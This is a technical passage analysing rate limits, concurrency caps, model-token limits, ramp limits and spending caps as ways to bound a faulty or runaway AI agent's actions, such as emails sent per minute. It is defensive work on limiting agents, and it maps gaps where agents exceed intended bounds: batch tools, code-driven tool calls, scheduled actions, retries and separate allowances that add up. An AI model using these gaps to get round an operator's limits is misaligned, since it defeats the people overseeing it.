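Processing can be the bigger problem. In ClassDojo's log, deleting old timestamps took longer the more requests a user had made. The company found that a limiter meant to protect the service could help a single address overwhelm it. In tests, the log used about 40% of the database's processor capacity, and the counter that replaced it used about 1% under the same load. Let's Encrypt had a similar problem because its limiter counted rows in the main database. After Frank and colleagues switched to storing one timestamp per limit, operations on that database fell by 80%.

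The log's memory use matters for a public service with millions of users, but much less for a company restricting its own agents. Guan estimates that a log of 60 emails a minute takes 480 bytes per agent, or 480 kilobytes for a thousand agents. At that scale, saving memory is a poor reason to accept the counter's looser limit on irreversible actions.

### When to add a short window or a minimum gap

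A sliding-window log still lets an agent use its whole allowance at once, so a limit of 1,000 emails a day permits 1,000 in the first second. If the full allowance could do unacceptable harm before anyone reacts, the operator needs a second limit with a shorter window, as long as the reaction time. For example, if an alarm stops the agent within 30 seconds and the mailbox owner can tolerate ten bad emails, the second limit should be ten in any 30 seconds.

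Adding a shorter limit may achieve little if it is chosen without regard to how quickly someone can stop the agent. ClassDojo suggests combining 100 requests a minute with two a second, and the limits guide pairs two a second with ten a minute. If an operator adds a two-a-second log to the 60-a-minute one, an agent can send only two emails at once and 20 in the first ten seconds, but it can still send all 60 in just under 30 seconds. The extra limit helps if someone stops the agent within ten seconds, but not if they take a minute.

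The short window should also use a sliding-window log, because a fixed window of any length can allow twice its limit. If an operator enforces Polli and colleagues' limits of 10 requests a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour with logs, a client can't exceed them in any second, minute or hour. With fixed windows aligned to the clock, a client can send 20 requests at once, 120 within a minute and 2,000 within an hour.

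A minimum gap is the better choice when even two actions in quick succession cause trouble, or when each action should wait for a check on the previous one. ClassDojo's first limiter had one so that a teacher's phone would not buzz several times in a row during class. A half-second gap spreads 60 emails over about 30 seconds. A one-second gap limits the agent to 60 a minute, so a separate limit of 60 a minute is unnecessary.

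Some limiters also block a client that exceeds the limit. Cloudflare's *Request rate calculation* gives an example rule that allows one request in ten seconds and blocks the client for ten minutes after a second one. Suppose an operator adds the same block to a limit of 60 emails a minute. An agent that keeps sending as fast as it can sends 60 emails, triggers the block, and repeats this every ten minutes, so it sends 360 emails in an hour instead of 3,600. An agent that spaces its emails a second apart never triggers the block and still sends 3,600. The block therefore doesn't lower the hourly maximum, but it sharply reduces the harm from an agent stuck in a fast loop.

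### The rate designs compared

The table gives the most emails each design can admit. The limit is 60 a minute unless a row gives other settings. The token-bucket figures come from b + rt, so those in the last two columns are one higher than the envelope's strict definition gives.

| Design | At once | In any 60 seconds | In any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap of one second | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
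| Token bucket, 1 credit, one back every second | 1 | 61 | 3,601 |
| Token bucket, 10 credits, one back every 1.2 seconds | 10 | 60 | 3,010 |
| Token bucket, 60 credits, one back every second | 60 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Two token buckets: 5 credits, one back every 10 seconds; 60 credits, one back every minute | 5 | 11 | 120 |
| Fixed window on the clock | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Fixed window from the first request | 119 | 119 | 3,659 |
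| Sliding-window log | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Sliding-window counter, whole-second clock | 60 | 119 | 3,630 |
| Two logs: 2 a second and 60 a minute | 2 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Three logs: 10 a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |

The designs that average 60 requests a minute differ by less than 2% in their hourly maximums, but their initial bursts range from 1 to 120 requests. They all count a request when the limiter admits it, regardless of how long it runs.

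## What does a limit on simultaneous calls bound, and what does it leave open?

A concurrency limit caps the number of calls running at once, so the number per minute depends on how long each call takes. If the cap is c and every call lasts at least d seconds, at most about c(1 + t/d) calls can start in any t seconds. With a cap of ten, an agent can send 100 emails a minute if each takes six seconds to send, and 6,000 if each takes a tenth of a second.

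### Taking and returning a slot

The limiter gives each key a fixed number of slots. A call takes a slot when it starts and returns it when it ends. ptarjan (2017), in *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, gives example code for a limiter of this kind at the payments company Stripe. It allows each user 100 calls at a time and keeps a list of the ones in progress:

1. Delete any entry that is at least 60 seconds old.
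2. Count the entries that remain.
3. If there are fewer than 100, add an entry with the current time and admit the call.
4. Otherwise, refuse the call with a 429 error.
5. When an admitted call finishes, delete its entry.

Without step 5, this would be a sliding-window log of 100 calls a minute, but that step means a short call uses almost none of the allowance. The code's test makes 1,001 calls in a row, each finishing before the next begins, and the limiter admits them all. A comment in the test reads, "Pounding the server is fine as long as you finish the request".

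According to Stripe's post, the company used a concurrency limit because its most expensive operations regularly ran short of computing resources when users made too many requests at once, and the limit solved the problem. A slow call occupies a server for as long as it runs, so the number of calls in flight is a good measure of load, though a poor measure of how many emails have gone out.

### Slots that don't come back

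If the calling program crashes, step 5 never happens. Without a timeout, ten crashes would permanently use up ten slots. Stripe's code therefore discards entries after 60 seconds. An example in *Ent Rate Limiting*, from the manual for the background-job tool Sidekiq, uses 50 slots and a 30-second timeout.

A timeout can't distinguish a crashed call from a slow one. When a call outlasts the timeout, the limiter can give its slot to another call while the first is still running. Sidekiq counts these cases, calls them "very bad" and warns that they can break the limit. If each call takes five minutes under Stripe's 60-second timeout and the cap is 100, the limiter admits another 100 calls every minute, and 500 are running by the fifth minute.

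Checking the clock just before acting doesn't fix this, because a program can pause between the check and the action, as Kleppmann (2016) points out about locks that only one program may hold. The network can also delay a message, as it did for about 90 seconds in one incident at GitHub. Kleppmann proposes that the lock service issue a higher number each time it grants the lock, and that the storage server reject any write with a lower number than one it has already seen. With ten slots, each slot would need its own series of numbers, and the service that carries out the action would have to check them. If an email service doesn't do that, the operator needs a timeout longer than any call can last, and has to cut off calls that would exceed it.

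Slots can also run out when calls depend on each other. Suppose ten agents hold all ten slots, and each is waiting for a helper that needs its own slot. No helper can start, so all ten agents wait until something times out. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, part of the manual for a system that runs software across many machines, warns of such deadlocks. One of its solutions is to exempt the inner calls from the limit, but then nothing caps them.

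### Little's law

Over any period, the average number of calls in flight equals the rate at which calls start multiplied by their average duration. This is Little's law, usually written

L = λW,

where L is the average number in flight, λ is the rate and W is the average duration. It takes its name from John Little, who published a proof in 1961.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose N calls are made during a period of length T that begins and ends with no calls in flight. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) represents each call as a horizontal bar as long as the call lasts. Let A be the combined length of the bars. The number of bars above any moment is the number of calls in flight then, so the average number in flight is A/T. The rate is N/T and the average duration is A/N, so their product is also A/T.

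For example, if 100 calls of six seconds each all start and finish within one minute, they take 600 seconds in total, so an average of ten are in flight during that minute. This is true even if the calls arrive unevenly or finish out of order. Little gives the example of a supermarket, where customers arrive at different rates through the day and the law still holds exactly over the whole day.

A cap of c simultaneous calls limits the average rate to c/W, where W is the average time per call. In AWS's example for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, 10 simultaneous calls give 10 completions a second if each takes one second, 20 if each takes half a second, and 5 if each takes two seconds. The same concurrency limit therefore allows a higher rate when the service gets faster.

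### Deriving the envelope

Little's law describes averages, so a burst can exceed the rate it gives. Suppose half of an agent's calls take 0.1 seconds and the other half take 11.9 seconds, for an average of six. With ten slots, the law gives a long-run maximum of 100 calls a minute. But the agent could make 6,000 short calls in the first minute and then spend almost two hours on 6,000 long ones.

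The envelope therefore depends on the shortest call. A slot can't start a new call until the previous one ends, so starts on the same slot are at least d seconds apart. Each slot can start at most ⌈t/d⌉ calls in an interval of t seconds, and c slots can start

α(t) = c × ⌈t/d⌉,

which is always less than c(1 + t/d). A sliding-window log that allows c calls in any d seconds has the same envelope. The table shows what ten slots allow.

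| Shortest call | At once | In 10 seconds | In 60 seconds | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 600 |
| 6 seconds | 10 | 20 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 1 second | 10 | 100 | 600 | 36,000 |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 360,000 |

These figures count call starts. If an email can leave at any point during its call, ten emails could leave at the end of their calls and ten more at the start of the next calls, so 20 would leave almost together.

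A cap on simultaneous calls is strict only when the calls are slow. If each call takes a minute and the cap is ten, an agent can make at most ten calls in the ten seconds before someone responds to an alarm and stops it, whereas a 60-credit token bucket that refills at one credit a second would allow 70. If each call takes 0.1 seconds, the cap allows 1,000 calls in that time, while the bucket still allows 70. Lowering the cap helps only up to a point, because it can't go below one without stopping the agent, and a single slot still allows 600 emails a minute if each takes 0.1 seconds.

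A token bucket's envelope depends only on its own settings, but a concurrency limit's also depends on the service behind it. Network engineers control traffic in the same way. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (Bouillard, 2026) describes a network entry point that admits only a fixed amount of unacknowledged data. Each acknowledgement makes room for more, so a faster network admits more data. The caller may also be able to get more calls through by shortening them. In 2023, attackers exploited HTTP/2, a protocol that carries web traffic, by opening streams and cancelling them immediately, so a limit on open streams did not limit the rate of requests.

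### Adding a cap on the rate

Because of this gap, services often combine a concurrency limit with a rate limit. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives defaults of 50 calls in progress and 100 calls a second for live payments. With these defaults, the concurrency limit is tighter when calls take more than half a second on average (50 ÷ 100), and the rate limit is tighter when they take less.

Lambda has a similar pair of limits. It runs each call in an execution environment, a separate copy of the customer's program that handles one call at a time. By default, an account can have 1,000 calls running at once in each AWS region. This limit alone would allow 50,000 calls a second if each took 20 milliseconds. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* describes a second limit, on calls per second, equal to ten times the concurrency limit, or 10,000 by default. In one of its examples, a program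 takes 50 milliseconds per call and receives 20,000 calls a second. By Little's law it needs 1,000 environments, which the concurrency limit allows, but Lambda refuses half the calls because of the rate limit.

According to AWS's longer explanation of scaling, Lambda checks only the totals across all environments, so one environment can handle 50 short calls in a second if the others receive few. AWS's *Lambda quotas* describes the same rule as ten requests a second for each environment, but this is not a separate limit on each one.

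The rate limit also applies to individual functions, which are the programs that customers run on AWS Lambda. Suppose a company runs its agent's mail tool as a function and reserves ten environments for it, which also prevents it from using more. The agent can then make at most 100 calls a second, or 6,000 a minute, however short the calls are. That is still 100 times the 60 emails a minute that the mailbox owner wanted.

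GitHub, which hosts software projects, sets stricter limits. Its *Rate limits for the REST API* allows 100 simultaneous requests but only 90 seconds of processor time per minute. It gives total response time as a rough estimate of processor time. By that estimate, Little's law limits the average number of requests in progress to about 1.5. If each request takes 0.1 seconds, the concurrency limit alone would allow 60,000 requests a minute, while the processor limit would allow about 900. A separate limit, which comes closest to counting actions, generally allows only 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour for creating content such as comments.

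### Limiting how fast usage grows

Lambda also has a ramp limit, which lets each function add up to 1,000 environments every ten seconds. AWS's *Lambda scaling behavior* explains that this allowance refills continuously where possible and that a function can't save up more than 1,000. The limit therefore works like a token bucket that holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 100 a second.

If AWS has raised an account's concurrency limit to 7,000, the ramp limit lets an idle function start 1,000 environments at once and reach 7,000 after another minute. Under the default concurrency limit of 1,000, the ramp limit makes no difference, because a single function can take the whole allowance immediately. The ramp limit applies to each function separately, so two functions together can grow twice as fast as one. AWS uses it to protect against sudden growth in load, and it does not slow a mail tool with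 ten environments.

An operator can also set a function's concurrency limit to zero, which AWS describes as an off-switch. This setting stops new calls, but calls that have already started can keep running for up to 15 minutes, Lambda's usual maximum. The earlier cap of ten means that at most ten calls are still running at that point.

### Calls that return before the work is done

A slot covers only the time until the call returns, and many calls return before the work they start is finished. Suppose an agent has one slot and uses a mail tool that takes 50 milliseconds per call to schedule an email for nine o'clock the next morning. The agent can schedule 1,000 emails in 50 seconds with never more than one call in flight. At nine o'clock all 1,000 are due while the agent has no calls in flight, and they go out even if someone shut the agent down overnight.

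Lambda has a similar gap. Its tenfold rate limit covers synchronous calls, in which the caller waits for the result. AWS sets no limit on requests per environment for asynchronous calls, in which the caller does not wait, so ten environments that take 20 milliseconds per call could process 30,000 calls a minute.

One remedy is to put the limiter around the code that calls the outside service, which Sidekiq lets developers do within a background job. If the cap is five and 20 jobs start, five proceed and the other 15 wait for a slot. Sidekiq reschedules a job that waits too long, by default up to 20 times over about a day. As with any queue, someone who wants to stop the emails must also delete the waiting jobs.

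Another remedy is to hold the slot for longer. When a program changes a record in Kubernetes, the server has to notify every program watching that record. Kubernetes estimates how many notifications it will send and keeps the write's slots occupied for some extra time after the write is done. This works because the notifications follow immediately and the server can estimate the work they involve. Holding a slot overnight for a scheduled email would block the agent until morning, so a mail tool needs a separate cap on messages waiting to go out.

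Kubernetes exempts certain long-running requests from its concurrency limits, including those that run commands on a remote machine. These limits would not stop an agent with permission to run such commands from starting any number of them at once.

### Limits that adjust themselves

An adaptive concurrency limit changes its cap according to how well the service is coping. It falls when responses slow down or, in some designs, when errors increase, and it rises again when the service recovers. Envoy's *Adaptive Concurrency* describes the method used by Envoy, a program that passes requests on to a company's servers:

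1. From time to time, allow only a few requests through and measure how long they take. This gives the response time under light load, m.
2. Measure the recent response time under normal traffic, s.
3. Calculate the gradient, g = (m + B)/s, where B is an allowance for ordinary variation.
4. Set the new limit to g × (old limit) + √(old limit).

Suppose m is 100 milliseconds, B is 10 and the current limit is 100. If responses take 220 milliseconds, the gradient is 0.5 and the limit falls to 60. If they take 110 milliseconds, the gradient is 1 and the limit rises to 110. The square root in step 4 keeps raising the limit until responses slow down. Envoy's example configuration updates the limit every tenth of a second. After one second at 110 milliseconds, the limit would be about 220, unless the operator has set a lower maximum.

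Response times don't show whether the requests should have been made. An agent can send unwanted emails through a fast, healthy mail server without causing the limit to drop. The limit could also drop while the agent is behaving well, if the server is slow. In one case from Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023), a service's limit dropped because another service it relied on had slowed down, although traffic had not increased.

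Uber found that the limit on simultaneous calls to a healthy service could rise indefinitely, and now caps it at ten times the number of calls recently in flight. If an agent goes from two calls in flight to ten, the cap rises from 20 to 100. Uber wants this flexibility because a large batch job can increase traffic tenfold within seconds and a healthy service should accept it, but a runaway agent can cause the same increase.

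When a service is overloaded, its operator may protect the calls with the most serious effects. Stripe's code includes an overload limiter that drops less important traffic, such as analytics, and spares requests that create charges or move money. InfoQ (2025) reports that Netflix's data systems favour writes over reads during an overload, because losing a write can lose data, while a program can easily repeat a read. Deleting a record is also a write, so a policy like this could let a faulty agent's deletions through while refusing other programs' harmless lookups.

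## How do limits on requests, model tokens and simultaneous calls interact?

A request has to pass every limit that applies to it, and the kind of work determines which limit is reached first. An agent that reads long documents reaches the input-token limit first, one that writes long replies reaches the output-token limit, and a program that makes thousands of tiny requests reaches the request limit. An agent can stay within all of these limits and still make a thousand tool calls a minute.

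### Every limit must pass

OpenAI limits requests and model tokens separately, per minute and per day, and a customer can reach any of these limits first. In OpenAI's example, the limits are 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit but use only 2,000 tokens, about 1.3% of the token limit.

Amazon's AgentCore gateway, which passes agents' calls on to models and tools, lets a company combine limits on requests, tokens and simultaneous calls. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, a request proceeds only if every limit allows it. If AWS and the company both limit the same thing, the lower limit applies.

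AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains why one measure isn't enough. A retry loop produces many requests, a hard reasoning task uses many tokens, and a long research session holds a connection open with little traffic. A request limit alone doesn't capture these differences. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) notes that the gateway counts a 50-millisecond request and a 90-second request as one each.

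AWS's third limit is a concurrency limit, although its unit, "connections per second", suggests a rate. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* defines it as the maximum number of requests in flight at any time.

The gateway also lets requests through when its limiting service is unavailable or when it can't match a request to a key. AWS therefore warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

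### Turns per minute with Claude Fable 5.2

Suppose a service allows R requests, I input tokens and O output tokens a minute, and each turn of an agent uses one request, i input tokens and o output tokens. The most turns the agent can sustain in a minute is

min(R, I/i, O/o).

Anthropic's first standard tier limits Claude Fable 5.2 to 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If each turn an agent takes reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the input limit allows 25 turns a minute, the output limit 100 and the request limit 4,000. The agent can therefore take at most 25 turns a minute.

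Most agents send the whole conversation so far back to the model on each turn, so the model reads the same text repeatedly. Caching lets the service reuse its earlier processing of that text. Anthropic counts tokens written to the cache toward the input limit, but not tokens read from it. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, a turn uses only 2,000 tokens of the input allowance, and the output limit becomes the tightest.

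| Type of turn | Counted input | Output | Turns allowed by input limit | Turns allowed by output limit | Turns a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation, no caching | 20,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Long conversation, 90% cached | 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Long report | 2,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| One-word label for a short message | 100 | 20 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

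In the long conversation, the input and output limits are equally tight when 75% of the input comes from the cache. The request limit is the tightest only in the last row. For it to be the tightest, the average turn must use fewer than 125 counted input tokens and fewer than 25 output tokens, which is too few for most agents.

The first turn of a conversation has nothing to read from the cache unless another conversation has already stored the same opening, so an organisation that starts many unrelated conversations may stay close to the lower figure of 25.

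A developer can add a concurrency limit, such as ten model calls at a time. If each call took 30 seconds, this limit would allow at most 20 turns a minute by Little's law, making it the tightest limit for both long conversations. If each call took five seconds, it would allow 120 turns a minute and affect neither conversation.

### From turns to tool calls

If each of the 100 turns contains ten tool calls, the agent makes 1,000 calls a minute. If each call sends an email, the agent sends almost 17 times the 60 emails a minute that the mailbox owner wanted.

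The output limit restricts tool calls a little, because the model has to write the name and inputs of each one. If a call takes at least 50 output tokens, 100,000 tokens are enough for at most 2,000 direct calls. To hold the agent to 60 calls a minute this way, an operator would have to set the limit at 3,000 output tokens a minute, which is enough for only three ordinary turns.

A developer can also limit Claude to one tool call per reply, which in the example above reduces the maximum from 1,000 calls a minute to 100. This option doesn't work when Claude writes a program that calls the tools. According to Anthropic, calling ten tools directly uses roughly ten times as many tokens as calling them from such a program and returning a summary. At that ratio, a token allowance that permits 100 direct calls would permit about 1,000 from a program.

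A single tool call can also contain several others. Anthropic shows developers how to build a "batch tool", which takes a list of calls and lets the developer's code run them together. Under a cap of one tool call per reply, the whole list would count as one call. Any of these methods can increase the number of emails without increasing the number of requests to the model.

### The monthly spending cap

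Anthropic also caps each organisation's monthly spending, at $500 on the first tier. Once an organisation reaches the cap, its requests fail until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. The cap therefore limits total usage over the month, while a per-minute limit lets the total keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At 25 turns a minute without caching, the agent spends $4 on input and $1 on output each minute, so it reaches $500 after 100 minutes and 2,500 turns.

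With 90% of the input cached, 100 turns a minute cost $5.96 if tokens written to the cache cost the same as other input. At that rate, the work reaches the spending cap in about 84 minutes, after about 8,400 turns and 84,000 tool calls. The highest standard tier has a $200,000 cap and an output limit eight times higher, so the same kind of work could run for about 70 hours and make more than 33 million tool calls.

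The spending cap eventually stops a runaway agent, but too late to help the mailbox owner. The number of emails it allows depends on the model's price, so switching the agent to a cheaper model would let it send more before reaching the cap.

### Charging for output before its length is known

A limiter can estimate a request's input tokens when the request arrives, but the output length is unknown until the response ends. The limiter can count output tokens against the limit in advance, during the response or afterwards.

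OpenAI counts a request's tokens against the limit before it generates the reply. It counts either the maximum output that the request asks for or an estimate of the request's tokens based on its number of characters, whichever is larger. Under a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute, a program that always sets the maximum to 10,000 tokens can make 15 requests a minute, even if the replies are only 500 tokens long. If it lowers the maximum to 1,000 and its prompts are short, it can make 150.

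This method can waste much of the allowance, particularly with reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before their answers. OpenAI counts both toward the maximum, so a developer has to set it high enough to cover both. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, a request that sets no maximum reserves the most the model can write, which is 64,000 tokens in AWS's example. Under a limit of 500,000 tokens, seven such requests would reserve 448,000, and an eighth would not fit.

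Refunding unused tokens reduces the waste. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service first deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output. It adjusts this amount as the model writes and returns the unused part at the end.

Anthropic counts output tokens toward the limit only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum reply length does not use up any of the limit. But many requests can start before any has produced output, and Anthropic's guide does not specify what happens if their unfinished replies reach the limit together. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, that endpoint cuts such replies off and marks each one to show why it ended.

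AgentCore gateway deducts an estimate of the input tokens before passing a request to the model, then records the actual input and output tokens once the response is complete. AWS acknowledges that usage can temporarily exceed the limit because of this delay.

An example shows how far these methods can differ. An organisation has a budget of 100,000 output tokens, with no refill, and 500 requests ready to send. Each request asks for up to 8,000 output tokens, but the model would write only 1,000. Input and other limits don't matter here.

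| When the limiter charges for output | Requests that can start at once | Most output in total |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, no refund | 12 | 12,000 |
| In advance, with a refund at the end | 12 | 93,000 |
| During the response, cutting it off at the limit | 500 | 100,000 |
| During the response, letting it finish | 500 | 500,000 |
| After the response | 500 | 500,000 |
| After the response, ten requests at a time | 10 | 109,000 |

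Reserving enough tokens for the longest possible reply before each call starts gives the firmest bound on token use. An operator who wants a hard ceiling on a misbehaving agent may accept that some reserved tokens go unused. A company selling access to a model has more reason to avoid such reservations, because they can cause the limiter to refuse customers who are well below their limits.

### How a concurrency limit bounds the overshoot

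The last row of the table has a much lower total because the only output the limiter has not recorded is from requests still in flight. If at most c requests can be in flight and each can produce at most m tokens, the unrecorded output is at most c × m tokens.

The same argument works for a loose token bucket, whose balance can go negative, if it charges after each response. Suppose it holds b tokens of allowance and regains r a second. If we ignore input, the model can write at most

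b + rt + cm

tokens in any t seconds. When the limiter admits its last request in the interval, the output already on record fits within b + rt. Everything still to come belongs to at most c requests, each with at most m tokens.

A sample configuration from AWS allows each caller 300 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute, with no concurrency limit. Suppose an agent sends 300 requests at once, each with 100 input tokens. The input totals 30,000 tokens, so the gateway can admit every request. If each reply runs to 10,000 tokens, the output totals 3 million tokens, or 60 times the token limit. A concurrency limit of ten would cut the overshoot to at most 100,000 tokens.

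Lowering the maximum length of a reply also reduces the possible overshoot. With ten simultaneous requests and at most 2,000 tokens per reply, the overshoot is at most 20,000 tokens. If each reply can contain up to ten tool calls, those ten requests can lead to another 100 calls after the budget has run out.

### Many tasks in one request

A customer who reaches the request limit with tokens to spare can put several tasks into each request, as OpenAI recommends. Under OpenAI's example limits of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, a program with 100-token tasks can finish 20 a minute if it sends them separately. If it puts 75 in each request, it can finish 1,500 a minute before it reaches the token limit.

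Both companies also accept large batches of requests that can wait. Anthropic's *Batch processing* gives a maximum of 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes per batch. On the first standard tier, an organisation can make 1,000 calls a minute to the batch service. Those limits alone would allow 100 million requests a minute, but a cap of 200,000 queued requests stops the organisation after two full batches.

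A batch request counts toward the cap on the queue until the model has processed it, so the cap works like a concurrency limit. By Little's law, a queue of 200,000 allows 200,000 requests an hour if each waits an hour, but 1.2 million if each waits ten minutes. Anthropic processes batches as fast as it can, and most finish within an hour.

For the long conversation without caching, other limits apply sooner. If each turn's 20,000 tokens take up about 80 kilobytes, a 256-megabyte batch holds only about 3,200 turns. At half the usual price, each turn in a batch costs ten cents, so the $500 monthly cap allows about 5,000 turns. Anthropic warns that a batch can slightly exceed the spending limit a customer sets for a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, because many requests run at once.

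OpenAI's Batch API allows 50,000 requests per batch and 2,000 new batches an hour, which would permit 100 million requests an hour. The company also caps the input tokens waiting for each model, and a customer with long prompts will usually reach that cap first. It sets no limit on the total output of batches.

Anthropic can also search the web, run code and connect to outside services while it processes a batch, and the model can take more steps in one turn than in an ordinary request. A single batch entry can therefore cause many actions while the customer's program is idle. Anthropic slows web searches from batches so that they don't exhaust the organisation's search limit. An operator who connects a mail service needs a separate limit on that service.

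Anthropic warns that a batch cancellation may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI allows up to ten minutes for requests already in progress.

### Separate allowances add up

The tightest limit governs only when the limits apply to the same requests. If a customer can send work through two services with separate allowances, the total allowance is the sum of the two. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic counts batches toward its ordinary limits, so an organisation can use its full batch and ordinary allowances at the same time.

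Different models can also have separate allowances. On its first tier, Anthropic lists ten models or groups of models, each with its own limits. Together they allow 25,000 requests, 17 million input tokens and 3.4 million output tokens a minute. The token totals are 34 times the input and output allowances of Claude Fable 5.2 alone. Fast mode, a quicker and more expensive version of some models, also has its own limits.

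OpenAI also makes the models in some families share a limit, so switching between those models doesn't increase the total. A company using AgentCore gateway can similarly set one limit for each user across all models. On Anthropic's service, an organisation's monthly spending cap covers all models, but as the earlier example showed, the cap can take more than an hour to stop an agent.

### Limits on how fast usage can grow

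A ramp limit can refuse requests even when usage is below every other limit. Anthropic sets it at the organisation's highest recent usage of a model in any one minute, plus a fixed step. With a starting amount S, a recent peak P, a step s and an ordinary limit L, the limit for the next minute is

min(L, max(S, P + s)).

Anthropic applies this rule to input and output separately. Both the starting amount and the step vary by model. Suppose the starting amount is 100,000 input tokens, the step is 50,000 and the ordinary limit is 500,000 a minute. An organisation that has been idle can use 100,000 tokens in the first minute, 150,000 in the second and 500,000 in the ninth. At 20,000 tokens a turn, its agent can take five turns in the first minute instead of 25, and 135 in the first nine minutes instead of 225.

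A ramp limit helps against a sudden malfunction because it restricts the burst and gives people some time to notice. This protection disappears if the organisation has recently been busy. After a recent peak of 450,000 tokens in a minute, a runaway agent can use the full 500,000 immediately. Caching also weakens the protection, because tokens read from the cache don't count. With 2,000 counted tokens a turn, the starting amount in the example allows 50 turns in the first minute, if the output ramp limit also allows them.

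As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Five such increases multiply traffic by 7.6 and six by 11.4, so tenfold growth takes about 90 minutes. The point at which OpenAI starts refusing requests depends on the model and on traffic at the time.

Usage grows differently under a fixed step than under a percentage rule. If Anthropic's step were 100,000 tokens, growth from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute would also take 90 minutes. After 45 minutes, the organisation could be using 5.5 million tokens a minute, compared with about 3.4 million under OpenAI's guide. The percentage rule allows most of the increase near the end, when someone may already have noticed the problem.

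Neither company's ramp limit depends on the number of tool calls. An agent can keep its token use steady and go from sending one email per turn to sending ten without triggering either limit. Batches are exempt from Anthropic's ramp limits.

### Retries and refused requests

The limits also interact with software that retries refused requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the company's libraries retry a request twice by default, so one request can become three attempts. The libraries increase the delay between attempts and follow the waiting time that the server gives.

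An agent framework may add its own retries. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies* describes a default of up to six attempts, with waits of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds between them. If a framework makes six attempts and its library makes three requests per attempt, one turn can generate 18 requests. A hundred agents hitting the same limit together could generate 1,800.

Because OpenAI counts failed attempts, these retries reduce the allowance for everyone who shares it. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether they count. OpenAI advises developers to turn off one layer of retries or include it in an overall limit on attempts and waiting time. It also recommends adding a short random delay so that programs refused at the same moment don't all retry together. AWS's own libraries include a retry quota that stops further attempts when too many have failed.

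Some refusals don't clear with a short wait. When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the server returns the same 429 status as it does for an ordinary rate limit, but doesn't include a waiting time. A program that checks only the status could keep retrying until the next month. Anthropic provides a separate error code so that developers can recognise this case and stop retrying.

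On AgentCore gateway, the order of the checks determines whether a refused request counts against a shared limit. The gateway applies rate limits before it checks whether the caller has permission. In one of AWS's examples, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute. If the company has forbidden an agent in that group from using a tool, the agent can still use up the group's allowance with 100 failed attempts. AWS recommends giving such callers a limit of zero, so that the gateway refuses them before their requests count against the shared limit. The gateway also checks individual limits before group limits and stops at the first refusal, so a user who keeps retrying after reaching an individual limit doesn't use up the group's allowance.

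A retry can also repeat an action. OpenAI warns developers not to resend a request automatically if the connection fails after they have started using the reply. For example, a model's reply may contain an instruction to send an email, and the agent may send it before the connection fails. If the program then resends the request, the model may write the instruction again, and the agent will send a second email. A limit on requests to the model counts the retry but not the second email, which requires a limit on the mail tool.

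## What happens when work is split across many agents?

If each of n agents has its own token bucket with burst size b and refill rate r per second, the group can take up to n(b + rt) actions in t seconds. For example, 100 agents with a burst size of 10 each can take 1,000 actions at once. If they share one bucket of 50 credits instead, they can take only 50 at once, and adding agents doesn't raise that limit.

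### Adding the envelopes

When each agent has its own token bucket, the combined flow has the sum of the bursts and the sum of the rates. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) credits this rule to René Cruz, a pioneer of network calculus. *TCP Slice* (2023) gives the same result for envelopes of any shape, so the rule also covers windows and concurrency limits. For example, 100 agents, each limited by a sliding-window log to 60 emails a minute, can send 6,000 emails at once.

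The table uses b + rt for the 100 agents. The shared bucket regains one credit a second.

| Arrangement | At once | In 60 seconds | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with 10 credits, 10 back a minute | 10 | 20 | 610 |
| 100 such agents, each with its own bucket | 1,000 | 2,000 | 61,000 |
| 100 agents sharing 50 credits, 60 back a minute | 50 | 110 | 3,650 |

The agents reach the combined maximum only if they all have full buckets and act together. Unrelated website visitors rarely do that, but agents often work on parts of one task, an arrangement called fan-out. They start at about the same time, and if they share faulty instructions, they make the same mistake. Some software also synchronizes their starts. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts one agent of a similar group first, holds the others for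 up to five seconds, and then releases them together so that they can all reuse the text the first one cached.

An operator could give each agent its own bucket and divide a fixed allowance among them. If 25 agents split 50 credits, each gets two, and the group can still take only 50 actions at once. But a busy agent can't use an idle one's credits, and the operator has to divide the allowance again whenever another agent starts. With 100 agents, each would get half a credit, and a strict bucket that holds less than one credit never admits anything. A shared bucket avoids these problems, but every server that runs the limiter has to use the same balance.

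### Choosing the key

A new key usually comes with a full bucket, so the easier it is to get new keys, the easier it is to exceed the intended limit. But when callers share a key, one of them can use up the others' allowance.

| Limiter counts by | Who can get another allowance | Who loses out if one caller uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Any agent, by making another call | Nobody else |
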